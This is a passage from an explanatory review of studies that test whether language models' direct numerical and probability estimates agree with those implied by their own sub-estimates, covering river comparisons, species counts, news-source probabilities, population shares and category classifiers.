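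The other two models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, each failed this control because of a single answer about the same set of batteries. DeepSeek had to estimate what percentage of the batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. Its sub-estimates were exactly right and implied 60.5%, but its direct answer was 67.35%, which is the rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly (132 out of 196). The match suggests that DeepSeek answered a different question rather than picking a random number near the right one. Potash asked DeepSeek this question only once, so it is unclear whether the model would misread it again.

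## Tests on factual quantities

Most tests on factual quantities use questions with a recorded answer, such as the length of a river. The researcher picks questions where one answer limits or determines another and checks whether the model's answers are consistent. This largely avoids decomposition error, but the tests rarely measure the gap between conflicting answers.

### Which river is longer?

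If a model gives a greater length for the Danube than for the Rhine, it should also name the Danube when asked which is longer. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, using ten open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took about 1,000 rivers from the Wikidata database, along with entries from nine other categories, including mountains, buildings, cities and stadiums, and paired each entry with two others.

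Lehmann and colleagues gave each model 12 prompts for every pair of items. They used three wordings to ask which item was larger and three to ask which was smaller, each with the two names in both orders. In separate prompts, they asked for each item's number in three wordings and kept the answer with the highest token probabilities. They then checked whether each choice matched the order of the two numbers.

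In general, the numbers put the two items in the right order substantially more often than the choices did. Some choices must therefore contradict the numbers, and the rate of contradictions is at least the difference between the two accuracies. For example, if the numbers were right for 80% of pairs and the choices for 65%, at least 15% of the choices would contradict the numbers.

Three superficial cues helped predict the choices: which item the prompt named first, which item was more famous, measured by page views, and whether a name was more closely associated with words like "longest" or words like "shortest", based on word co-occurrence. In a comparison of populations, the last cue favours Palermo over Islamabad, although Islamabad has almost three times as many inhabitants.

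Some of these cues are reasonable guides. The more famous country had the larger population in 68% of pairs. To measure the effect of each cue separately, Lehmann and colleagues drew a balanced sample in which each cue pointed to the right item half the time, whatever the other cues indicated and whether or not the model's own numbers were right. The order of the names had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Fame made a right answer about 10% to 25% more likely, and word association 5% to 15%. For most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the names mattered more than whether their own numbers were right.

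A simple statistical model based only on these cues predicted 59% of Llama 3 1B's choices and 60% of OLMo 2 1B's. The two models' own numbers predicted fewer, so their choices must have contradicted their numbers at least about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. For the two models with 32 billion parameters, the cues predicted 65% of the choices and the models' own numbers predicted more, so their choices contradicted their numbers less than about 35% of the time.

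Better numbers alone do not explain the larger models' more accurate choices. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave numbers that ordered the pairs more accurately than those of much larger models, yet their choices were less accurate. Lehmann and colleagues looked at pairs for which the numbers and the cues pointed to different items. When the 32-billion-parameter models followed their numbers, the two numbers were on average 0.79 standard deviations further apart than when they followed the cues. Their numbers also tended to be more accurate in those cases. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference in distance was only 0.04 standard deviations. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were not selective about when they followed their numbers either.

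Many of the larger models' contradictions therefore involved pairs with similar values, where noise can reverse the order. Suppose a model's answers for the length of each river have a standard deviation of 0.07 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, as the sub-estimates did in the haircut calculation. If one river is 10% longer than the other, the model's numbers will be in the wrong order about a third of the time, even if it always correctly chooses the longer river. If one is twice as long, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

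The order of the names can also make a model look incoherent. If a model always picks the river named first, half of its choices will contradict its numbers, whatever those numbers are. Lehmann and colleagues scored each of the 12 prompts separately, so the contradictions they counted include this kind of wording noise. Combining a model's choices across both orders would largely cancel this noise and come closer to measuring persistent incoherence.

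To test the effect of order, the researchers swapped the order of the two names in prompts where the numbers and the cues had both predicted the model's choice. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo 2 7B often reversed their answers, while Mistral 24B and OLMo 2 32B kept roughly four out of five of theirs. Accuracy also tended to fall when the prompt asked for the smaller item rather than the larger, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B.

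Some contradictions may come from the wording of the questions. The prompts ask for a city's population "including its metropolitan area", but the comparison asks only which city has the larger population, so a model can reasonably leave out the suburbs. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the true value, which makes the models' numbers look more accurate than they are. They also excluded cases without a valid answer, which removed 11% of Llama 3 8B's cases on average and 48% in the worst category.

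A researcher could also estimate the size of a disagreement by having the model compare one river with a series of others. Suppose the model estimates a river's length at 900 km but consistently ranks it as shorter than another river, which it estimates at 500 km. Its choices imply a length below 500 km, so the direct estimate is at least 1.8 times the implied one, a gap of +0.26 or more.

### What written reasoning changed

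Lehmann and colleagues also let three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before choosing. The models' accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the rate at which their choices agreed with their numbers rose by almost the same amount. The effects of all three cues became negligible for the two larger models, but the order of the names still mattered a great deal for Qwen3-1.7B.

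Agreement did not come close to 100%, although it could have, since a model can write down both numbers and compare them. In many of the replies that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and supply the numbers afterwards. In others, it skipped the reasoning or gave different numbers than it had when asked directly.

When asked for each height directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686 metres. When it reasoned about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and chose Mount Davis. The choice matches the estimates in its reasoning and is correct, since the true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. It still counts as a contradiction because the direct answers made Grand Colombier the lower mountain.

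The models gave their direct answers with reasoning switched off, so some of the remaining disagreement may come from the change of mode. The result also shows that two answers can conflict even when each follows from the numbers the model had produced at that point.

### Species counts that must be nested

Biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and families into orders. A genus therefore can't contain more species than its family, nor a family more than its order. In a 2026 forum post, an independent data scientist described a small test of whether language models' estimates for birds follow this rule. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the number of species in various genera, families, and orders, with a separate session for each group.

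Some models gave inconsistent answers, in addition to any errors about the true counts. With 54 questions per model, the test was too small to rank the strongest ones. The author estimated that distinguishing Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Opus 4.8 would take a sample of about 1,000, and distinguishing Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000.

This check has no formula error, because a family contains all the species in its genera by definition, but the two answers have to follow the same classification. Ornithologists regularly split and merge species, so a model might take the size of a genus from one list and the size of its family from another. Both answers could then be right for their own lists and still break the rule.

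The check is also weak, because an inequality allows a wide range of answers. If a genus has 20 species and its family has 200, a model that gives the correct count for the family can overestimate the genus ninefold and still pass. The check is more sensitive when the two groups are close in size, but then noise can cause a failure. If a family contains only one genus, the true counts are equal, so a coherent model whose answers vary a little would give the genus a higher count than the family up to half the time.

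For each group, the test asked for low, middle and high quantiles, which gives three checks per pair of groups instead of one. If a family has at most 50 species, each of its genera does too, so the probability that a genus has at most 50 species must be at least as high as the probability that its family does. The same is true for any other number, so each quantile for the genus must be no higher than the matching quantile for the family.

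In this invented example, the model passes the first two checks but fails the third.

| Estimated number of species | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus | 10 | 15 | 40 |
| Family | 20 | 30 | 35 |

A stricter test would be to ask about every genus in a family and compare the sum of the best estimates with the estimate for the whole family. This would measure the size of the gap instead of giving a pass or fail, but a large family would require many questions.

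### Mistakes that recur, and mistakes that don't

Two correct answers agree even if the model learned them separately, so their agreement is weak evidence of a common basis. Mistakes provide better evidence. Suppose a river is 700 km long, but a model gives 900 km when asked directly. If it also ranks this river as longer than one it correctly puts at 800 km, both answers reflect the same mistake. If it ranks this river as shorter, the ranking is correct but contradicts its estimate of 900 km.

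In the 2025 workshop paper *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein tested whether GPT-4o's mistakes were consistent. The mistakes were consistent across changes in the exact phrasing or language of the prompt, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein suggest that GPT-4o's answers may therefore not reflect a single model of the world.

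Persistent incoherence would produce this pattern, in which the model's answer stays the same when a question is reworded but changes when a different question is asked about the same fact. Researchers then couldn't establish coherence by rephrasing or translating one question. However, the finding concerns only one model and doesn't show how large such disagreements would be in estimates.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), a study of simple relations in time and space, describes a similar problem. Models sometimes contradicted themselves by placing the same event on different dates. Other models made errors when they considered the objects in a different order. The study proposes ways to make the answers more consistent but reports no effective way to ensure that they are also true.

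### Replacing a part with the model's own answer

An earlier test comes closer to comparing a direct estimate with an implied one. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) replaced part of a problem with the model's answer to that part. For the expression (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), they asked the model for 2 × 3. If it answered 6, they asked for 6 + (6 / 2) and compared the result with its answer to the original expression. The model did the rest of the arithmetic itself, which it does not do for an implied estimate.

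The test used 400 generated expressions with numbers up to 999 and up to five levels of nesting. GPT-4 and several versions of GPT-3 had to answer without writing out their working. Even the two most consistent models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, passed less than half the time.

In 90% of the failures, the model had solved the smaller expression correctly but gave a different final answer once the researchers replaced that expression with its value. Decomposition error can't explain this, because the rules of arithmetic are exact. The models always chose the most probable next token, which removed most of the random variation. However, each prompt included three to ten randomly chosen worked examples, and different examples could also have changed the answer.

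Filling in part of an expression also makes the problem easier. A model might calculate 6 + (6 / 2) correctly but fail on the original expression because it can't do all the steps at once. The two answers would then differ because of the model's limited arithmetic, not because it has conflicting estimates of any quantity.

The remaining 10% of failures show how the study mixes coherence with accuracy. Suppose a model answers 7 for 2 × 3, then gives 10 both for the original expression and for 7 + (6 / 2). Its answers agree with one another and would pass a test of coherence alone, but Chen and colleagues count them as inconsistent because the first answer is wrong.

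The models also had to translate 400 questions about American geography into a formal query language. To pass, a model had to translate a phrase such as "city with the most population" correctly and use that translation within its translation of the whole question. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 passed less than 65% of the time. About 41% of failures came from a wrong translation of the phrase. These models are now several generations old, so the pass rates on both tasks are mainly of historical interest.

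### Open estimation questions

None of these tests includes a quantity like the number of haircuts given nationwide, which a model is unlikely to have memorised and which depends on several other uncertain quantities. No large published study appears to compare models' direct estimates with those implied by their sub-estimates on such questions. The 2021 Fermi benchmark made this comparison on a small scale, but with weak models and formulas that were often meaningless.

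The other tests are a poor substitute. A model's wrong choice between two rivers doesn't show whether its direct estimate of a market's size would be 10% or ten times higher than the one its sub-estimates imply. The comparison also involves only two quantities of the same kind, whereas a Fermi estimate often multiplies several different ones, whose errors can build up or cancel. And reference works list river lengths, so failing to recall them consistently is different from making inconsistent estimates of something nobody has counted.

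The closest large study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measures accuracy rather than agreement between answers and sub-estimates. It uses 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 529 questions about 350 times. For the median model, 91% of the variance in the errors came from differences between questions and 9% from variation among answers to the same question. Averaging the answers of 30 copies of a model on the logarithmic scale therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

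Noise could still matter in a coherence test, even at 9% of the variance, because the total variance is very large. Half of all answers were wrong by more than a factor of about 70. If the errors had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, for example, 9% of the variance would correspond to a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of four. That much noise would hide a twofold gap based on single replies. Averaging 350 replies per question would remove almost all the random variation, but not any bias from the wording.

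In the same study, all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the turning point typically at about two million. Above that point, each tenfold increase in the true value made the estimate too low by a further factor of 1.6 to 3, depending on the model. If sub-estimates follow the same trend, a model will tend to underestimate a large national total and overestimate the rate per person. The direct estimate would then be below the one implied by the sub-estimates, as in the haircut example, even if the formula were perfect.

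The trend can't apply in full to familiar quantities, because even at its weakest it would turn a true value of five haircuts per person a year into an estimate of about 75. It also explains only about 17% of the variation in the models' average errors across questions. To test whether it produces a gap, a researcher would have to ask the same models for the parts in separate conversations and check whether the mean signed gap is negative.

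## Tests on probabilities and population shares

Researchers have compared language models' direct answers with their sub-estimates for probabilities, but not for everyday quantities. Scientist AI, a design for a safer AI system from the organisation LawZero, prompted Potash's test of seven current models. The predictor in this design can answer a question directly or average over possible explanations of the evidence, and its training penalises inconsistent probabilities so that the two methods should agree. Potash wanted to know how closely they agree in ordinary language models, which don't have this training.

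### A source that may be careful or careless

In the textile plant example, the exact probabilities satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The prompt doesn't include any of these five numbers, so a model has to work out each one from the records.

Claims like the one about the plant are true 30% of the time, and two sources other than the Vigoum Gazette contradict each other about it. Together, these facts imply a probability of closure of about 42%, or odds of 0.73 to 1. Then the Gazette reports that the plant will stay open. A careful source has a 15% chance of reporting this if the plant will close and an 85% chance if it won't, so the odds fall to 0.73 × 0.15/0.85 = 0.129, a probability of 11.4%. For a careless source, these chances are 45% and 55%, so the odds fall only to 0.73 × 0.45/0.55 = 0.597, a probability of 37.4%.

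The weights are the chances that the Gazette is careful or not. Overall, 65% of sources are careful, but the Gazette's record of one correct report out of three lowers its chance of being careful to about 24%. Its new report agrees with the balance of the other evidence, which raises that chance slightly, to 25.8%. The case where it is careful then contributes 0.029 to the total of 0.307, and the case where it is not contributes 0.278.

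Potash built four families of questions. One is about news sources like the Gazette. Another is about the pump with three possible faults, which the model has to diagnose from an inspection log. A third is about the batteries with an imposed charging method.

The fourth family uses claims that combine several facts. In one claim, a fictional publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, who writes about certain subjects. News sources of varying reliability report on the separate facts. The probability that the publisher publishes the author is 48.7%, and if it does, the whole claim is true with probability 93.9%. If it doesn't, the claim is false, so that case adds zero to the weighted average, and the claim's probability is 0.487 × 0.939, or about 46%.

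The questions about news sources, pumps and combined claims come in two versions. One states every rate as a number, and the other uses only phrases such as "usually" or "rare as a cause". The battery questions always give numbers, which makes seven groups. Potash drew 20 items from each group, but used only five from each of the numerical groups on news sources, pumps and batteries, because the models solved these almost perfectly. That left 95 items, or 1,590 prompts including the rewordings, and all seven models answered them.

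### Results for seven models

The table shows gaps in log-odds. The persistent gap and the noise come from the questions that Potash asked in three wordings.

| Model | Mean absolute gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
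| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

The last two columns are root-mean-square figures (the square root of the average square), which a few large gaps can raise substantially. They can therefore exceed the mean absolute gap, as they do for DeepSeek, so comparing models within a column makes more sense than comparing columns.

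The direct and implied estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6.1 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The test found no reliable difference between GPT and Opus, but both were clearly more coherent than Gemini, GLM and Haiku. DeepSeek differed reliably only from Haiku.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean absolute gap, and rewording a question moves their gaps by similar amounts. GLM's gaps on a question scatter around a value close to zero, so they largely cancel when averaged over wordings. Gemini's often scatter around a value further from zero. The persistent gap and the variation from wording add as squares, so a single gap has a typical size of √(0.11² + 0.53²) = 0.54 for GLM and √(0.28² + 0.50²) = 0.57 for Gemini. Averaging over nine wordings with independent noise would reduce these to 0.21 and 0.33, and adding more wordings would make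 them approach the persistent gaps of 0.11 and 0.28.

The test shows that Gemini's persistent gap is above zero, but not that it is larger than GLM's, because the two intervals overlap. The estimate of 0.00 for Opus also doesn't prove that Opus is more coherent than GPT. Opus's answers vary more with wording, so its true persistent gap could be as high as 0.14.

These estimates are based on only 83 comparisons, and the models ran at different effort settings. Four ran on medium, GLM and DeepSeek ran on high because they have no medium setting, and Grok ran on low because Potash projected that medium would cost about $94. The ranking therefore reflects the settings as well as the models. The study is a single-author preprint, but its code and data are public, and running the whole test on Haiku cost less than a dollar.

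### Where the gaps appear

The mean absolute gap depends heavily on the kind of question, as these figures for four of the models show.

| Questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM 5.3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, numbers given | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News sources, numbers given | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Pump, verbal | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| News sources, verbal | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
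| Combined claims, numbers given | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Combined claims, verbal | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

When a question about pumps or news sources gives every number, all seven models can do the calculation, and no model's average gap exceeds 0.055. On the verbal pump questions, every model except GLM has a gap of 0.11 or less, so turning words into numbers doesn't cause large gaps by itself. The largest gaps occur when a model has to both interpret verbal descriptions and judge several connected claims.

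The gaps on the combined claims also differ in direction. When the prompt gave the numbers, Haiku's direct estimates averaged 0.22 log-odds higher than its implied ones. DeepSeek's averaged 0.19 higher on the verbal version. These two results would fit a tendency to overestimate the chance that several things are all true, a familiar human error. But Gemini's direct estimates on the verbal version averaged 0.32 lower than its implied ones.

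Some of this persistent incoherence may come from calculation errors. Potash found that DeepSeek's persistent gap was 0.36 on numerical items, which gave every number, and 0.19 on verbal ones, though both intervals are wide. Since its gaps on the simpler numerical questions were almost zero, the 0.36 must come mainly from the combined claims. Those require a long calculation from the numbers in the prompt, and a model that makes the same mistake in all three wordings will show a persistent gap even if it has no settled opinion about the fictional publisher. Gemini shows the opposite pattern, with 0.09 on the numerical items and 0.35 on the verbal ones, so its inconsistency seems to come more from how it interprets the descriptions.

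### Longer reasoning did not reduce the gap

The two most coherent models reasoned the least, with 400 to 500 tokens per answer. Grok, GLM and Gemini used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent, while DeepSeek used 16,900 and came third. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways.

Comparing questions within one model doesn't show whether longer reasoning causes incoherence either. GPT reasoned slightly less on questions where its gap was larger (a correlation of −0.22), while Haiku reasoned slightly more (+0.25). Haiku's correlation could be positive because harder questions both lengthen the reasoning and widen the gap.

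Potash's best comparison uses three wordings of the same question, which keeps the difficulty constant. If longer reasoning helped, wordings that triggered more of it should have smaller gaps. The correlations between reasoning length and gap size ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero. These results cover only the natural variation at one effort setting, so they don't show what happens when a user turns reasoning off or raises the effort. In the earlier study of rivers and cities, turning reasoning on made the choices of three Qwen3 models agree with their numbers more often.

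### Which of the two answers was wrong

The implied estimate was closer to the exact value than the direct estimate in only 39% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the model. Combining the sub-estimates lowered the average error from 0.73 to 0.66 log-odds for Gemini and by 0.01 for GPT and Grok, but raised it from 0.50 to 0.64 for Haiku.

Some of these comparisons mean little. When a model gets almost exactly the right answer both ways, rounding decides which answer is closer. For the verbal questions, the exact value comes from hidden numbers that Potash translated into phrases. A model that takes "usually" to mean 70% when the hidden rate is 80% is counted as wrong, although its reading is reasonable. Average errors for both direct and indirect estimates were between 0.63 and 0.72 on the verbal questions and at most 0.13 on the numerical ones.

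The comparisons with a gap above 0.5 are more informative.

| Model | Comparisons with a large gap | Error of direct estimate | Error of implied estimate | Implied estimate closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Grok 4.7 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 50% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16 | 0.75 | 1.09 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 28% |

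When the direct and implied estimates contradict each other, the direct one is usually less accurate for Gemini, and the implied one is usually less accurate for Haiku. DeepSeek's errors were mainly in the weights, such as the probability that a source is careful. These are rough indications, based on 16 to 32 comparisons per model. GPT had two large gaps and Opus had four, too few to draw conclusions.

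The size of the gap was a better guide to the direct estimate's error than its direction was. In all seven models, direct estimates tended to be less accurate where the gap was larger, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Their errors were two to five times as large where the gap was above 0.5 as where it was 0.1 or less. Part of this is arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same number differ by 0.5, their errors must add up to at least 0.5.

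### Splitting a population

A model can also estimate what share of a population holds an opinion. In *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, a July 2026 preprint, Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether such estimates obey the law of total probability. They split a population into two groups, split each of those into two again, and so on, forming a binary tree. At every level, the groups cover the whole population without overlapping. They then asked models about each group, combined the answers at each level into an estimate for the whole population, and compared the estimates across levels.

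In this invented example, a model estimates what share of a country's adults want bars to stay open later. Adults under 50 make up 60% of the adult population, split between city dwellers (40% of all adults) and people in the countryside (20%). The other 40% are older, and half of them live in cities.

| Groups the model is asked about | Calculation | Estimate for all adults |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | direct answer | 58% |
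| Under 50; 50 and over | 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 40% | 49% |
| Each age group, split into city and countryside | 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 36% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% | 45.2% |

A coherent model would give the same figure at every level of the tree. The direct estimate is 12.8 percentage points higher than the one from the four smallest groups, a gap of +0.52 log-odds. Much of the gap arises at the first split, where the direct estimate is 58% but the model's answers for the two age groups imply 49%. The model gave 55% for adults under 50, but its answers for the two halves of that group imply 52%. For older adults, it gave 40%, but its answers for the smaller groups imply 35%.

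Wolf and colleagues found widespread violations in current frontier models across several subjects. They looked most closely at persona prompts, which describe a person or group, such as a woman over 50 in the countryside, and ask the model to answer accordingly. Estimates they built from smaller groups often matched human data better than the direct estimate for the whole population, a pattern they call the "macro fallacy". The model in the invented example would show this fallacy if a survey had found that 45% of adults want longer opening hours, because each split brings the estimate closer to 45%.

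The pattern held for different trees and estimation tasks. Wolf and colleagues conclude that models contain relevant information about subgroups, but their estimates for the whole don't reliably reflect it.

Averaging out unrelated errors could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model's errors for the four smallest groups are each as large as its error for all adults, but unrelated to one another. The weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the typical error of the combined estimate is √(0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.53 times as large. Asking four questions would nearly halve the error even if the model were no more accurate about each group than about all adults. A fair test of the macro fallacy would therefore compare the combined estimate with an average of equally many direct answers to differently worded questions. If the direct answers all err in the same direction, as they would if the model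 had a fixed bias about the population, averaging them won't help. An advantage for the subgroups would then be evidence of unused knowledge.

Personas also complicate the comparison. When a prompt describes one woman over 50, the model answers as that woman, but the formula requires the share of all such women who would give that answer. If 60% of them hold an opinion, a model that plays a typical member may express it every time, and combining those answers would exaggerate the majority's share in each group. Asking for a percentage, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

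### Broad and narrow categories

Joy's two classification systems are Jev, a commercial service from the company TypeSafe, and Laya, a small model with about 421 million parameters. They received 500 factual questions to sort by type of answer, 1,000 requests to a digital assistant and 1,000 voice commands. People had already labelled each input with a broad and a narrow category.

For each input, Joy asked for the broad category, the narrow category, and the narrow category assuming a given broad category was correct. Joy repeated the last question for every broad category, including the wrong ones. The assistant requests, for example, have 10 broad and 150 narrow categories, so each request took 12 questions, for a total of 36,000 per system.

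Joy added up the narrow probabilities from the direct question and compared the totals with the broad probabilities. The disagreement is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. A value of 0 means the two sets match, and 0.35 means 35% of the probability would have to move to another category for them to match.

Joy also multiplied the probability of each broad category by the probability of each narrow category within it. The recombined answer is the narrow category with the highest product.

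| Inputs | System | Disagreement on broad categories | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Jev | 0.22 | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| Assistant requests | Jev | 0.35 | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| Voice commands | Jev | 0.26 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| Factual questions | Laya | 0.42 | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Assistant requests | Laya | 0.59 | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| Voice commands | Laya | 0.69 | 23.8% | 33.0% |

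Recombining made Jev less accurate on all three collections and Laya more accurate. Jev was still the more accurate system throughout.

One of the factual questions is how far the service line is from the net in tennis. The right narrow category is "distance", which belongs to the broad category "numeric". When Laya chose among all 50 narrow categories, it gave "sport" 94% and "distance" 0.01%. When it chose among the six broad categories, it gave "numeric" 97%, and within "numeric" it gave "distance" 98%. Multiplying these two gives "distance" 95%, so recombination corrected Laya's confident mistake. Jev gave "distance" 83% directly and 71% after recombination, and was right both times.

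When Jev failed, it had often chosen the wrong broad category. On the assistant requests, Joy also tried a simpler method, which picks the most probable broad category and then the most probable narrow one within it. This method made 354 mistakes, and in 317 of them the broad category was wrong. When Jev had the right broad category, it chose the right narrow one 94.6% of the time. On the factual questions, Laya failed more often on the narrow category. It chose the wrong broad category for 54 of 500 questions, and the right broad category but the wrong narrow one for another 279.

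Some of Jev's mistakes look like decomposition error. When asked to classify a request for help with paying an electricity bill, Jev gave 100% to "pay bill", the correct narrow category. The collection files "pay bill" under "banking", but the question about broad categories lists only their names, and Jev favoured "utility", which fits everyday English. It gave "banking" 0%, so the product for "pay bill" was also zero. A system that doesn't know how the collection groups its categories can violate the formula without contradicting itself. Joy selected this case because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how common such misunderstandings are.

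Conflicting judgments are not the only source of Laya's disagreement. When Joy changed the order of the options, Laya's direct answer changed in 62% to 77% of comparisons, compared with 6% to 20% for Jev. Joy ran the main test with only one order per question, so the results don't separate wording noise from persistent incoherence. Laya's software also rescales probabilities according to the number of options. It squares their ratios when there are 11 or more options, so 2 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, but leaves them almost unchanged when there are six to ten. On the assistant requests, one question has 10 broad categories and the other has 150 narrow ones, so their probabilities are scaled differently and would disagree even if the system's underlying scores were compatible.

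Disagreement was less closely related to error than in Potash's study. Using another measure of how far the direct and recombined probabilities differ, Joy found more disagreement on wrongly classified inputs in five of the six combinations of system and collection, all except Jev on the factual questions. Jev also showed large disagreement on the assistant requests, even though its direct answers were 91% accurate. About a third of the probability was in different broad categories depending on how Joy asked.

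Greater accuracy did not always make the stated confidence more reliable. On the voice commands, recombining raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 4.6 to 12.4 points. Software that acts only when confidence exceeds a threshold could therefore do worse with the more accurate answers.

Joy describes the study as exploratory and narrowed its scope after seeing partial results. The study covers two systems built for classification, so the size of the disagreement doesn't apply to chatbots.

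### Why recombining helped in some cases

The three studies use the same rule but differ in where the weights come from and how the researchers judge accuracy.

| Study | Source of the weights | Standard of accuracy | Effect of recombining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potash | The model's own probability for each case | Exact value calculated from the question's data | Closer in 39% to 49% of comparisons |
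| Wolf and colleagues | Each subgroup's share of the population | Human data | Often closer |
| Joy | The system's own probability for each broad category | Labels from people | Worse for Jev, better for Laya |

Errors in the weights of a weighted average affect the result, as do errors in the components. With two cases and correct components, the error in the average equals the error in one weight times the difference between the components. If a model gives the Gazette a 50% chance of being careful instead of 25.8%, the implied estimate changes by (0.50 − 0.258) × (0.114 − 0.374) = −0.063, which is the six-point shortfall of the incoherent model in the first section.

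Potash kept only questions in which the components clearly differ, so wrong weights always matter in this test. The weights are also hard to estimate, because the model must infer them from track records or inspection logs. On the numerical questions, the models' average error was 0.13 log-odds for the weights and 0.07 for the components. Weights are easier to get when they are the shares of a population's subgroups, because a census can supply them, and even a model that has to estimate them is recalling common statistics about age or place of residence.

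The direct answers may also differ in quality. Potash's questions contain all the evidence needed to calculate the target, and the models reasoned before they replied. When asked for the total, the models could have calculated the weighted average themselves, in which case asking for the parts separately adds chances for error. A question about public opinion doesn't include such data, and a model that answers from a general impression has more to gain from considering the groups one by one.

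Joy's results fit the same explanation. On the assistant requests, Jev named the right broad category only 68.3% of the time when asked for it, but its direct narrow answers were correct 91.0% of the time. A correct narrow category always lies in the correct broad one, so Jev's direct answers already contained better information about the broad category than the answers Joy used as weights. On the factual questions, Laya's broad answers were right 89.2% of the time and its direct narrow answers only 28.8%, so the broad answers could add much more information.

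Because the exact weights are known for Potash's data, a researcher could combine them with each model's own component estimates and check whether the results are more accurate than the model's direct estimates. If so, poor weights would explain why recombining rarely helped. Otherwise, the models' answers for the separate cases would be no better than their answers for the whole.

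## Which answer is closer to the truth, and what to do when they disagree

Suppose the gap in the haircut example remains after the questions are repeated and reworded many times. The model's direct answer for the total is still 150 million, but its sub-estimates, six haircuts per person and a hairdressers' share of 0.8, still imply 240 million. Anyone who needs a single number has to choose one or combine them.

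### When the implied estimate is more accurate

Define an answer's error as its base-10 logarithm minus that of the true value. If the formula multiplies its parts and is exact, the error of the implied estimate is the sum of the errors of the sub-estimates. If those errors average zero over many questions and are independent of one another, their variances add up. The implied estimate is then typically more accurate if

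sum of the variances of the sub-estimates < variance of the direct estimate.

The calculation resembles the one for wording noise, but these variances measure distance from the truth, so they include mistakes a model makes every time.

If three factors are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.176 in log10 units, their product has a standard deviation of √3 × 0.176 = 0.305, so it is typically off by a factor of 2.0. A direct estimate that is typically off by a factor of 3 (0.477) is clearly worse. Even a product of seven such factors would be slightly better than the direct estimate.

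If the errors are normally distributed and the direct estimate's error is independent of the errors in the three factors, the implied estimate is closer to the truth on 64% of questions and the direct estimate on the other 36%.

The advantage shrinks if the factors' errors tend to go in the same direction. For instance, a model that bases its estimates on city dwellers may overestimate both the number of haircuts per person and the share that hairdressers give. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the three-factor product is 3 × 0.176² × (1 + 2ρ).

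| Correlation between the factors' errors | Typical error of the product | Typical error of the direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 3 |
| 0.5 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 3 |
| 1 | factor of 3.4 | factor of 3 |

In this example, the direct estimate is better when the correlation is above about 0.72. Negative correlations make the product more accurate, because an overestimate of one factor then tends to come with an underestimate of another.

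The condition also applies only if the errors don't tend to go in the same direction. If a model always estimates each of the three factors 20% too high, the product is always 73% too high.

### Experiments with people

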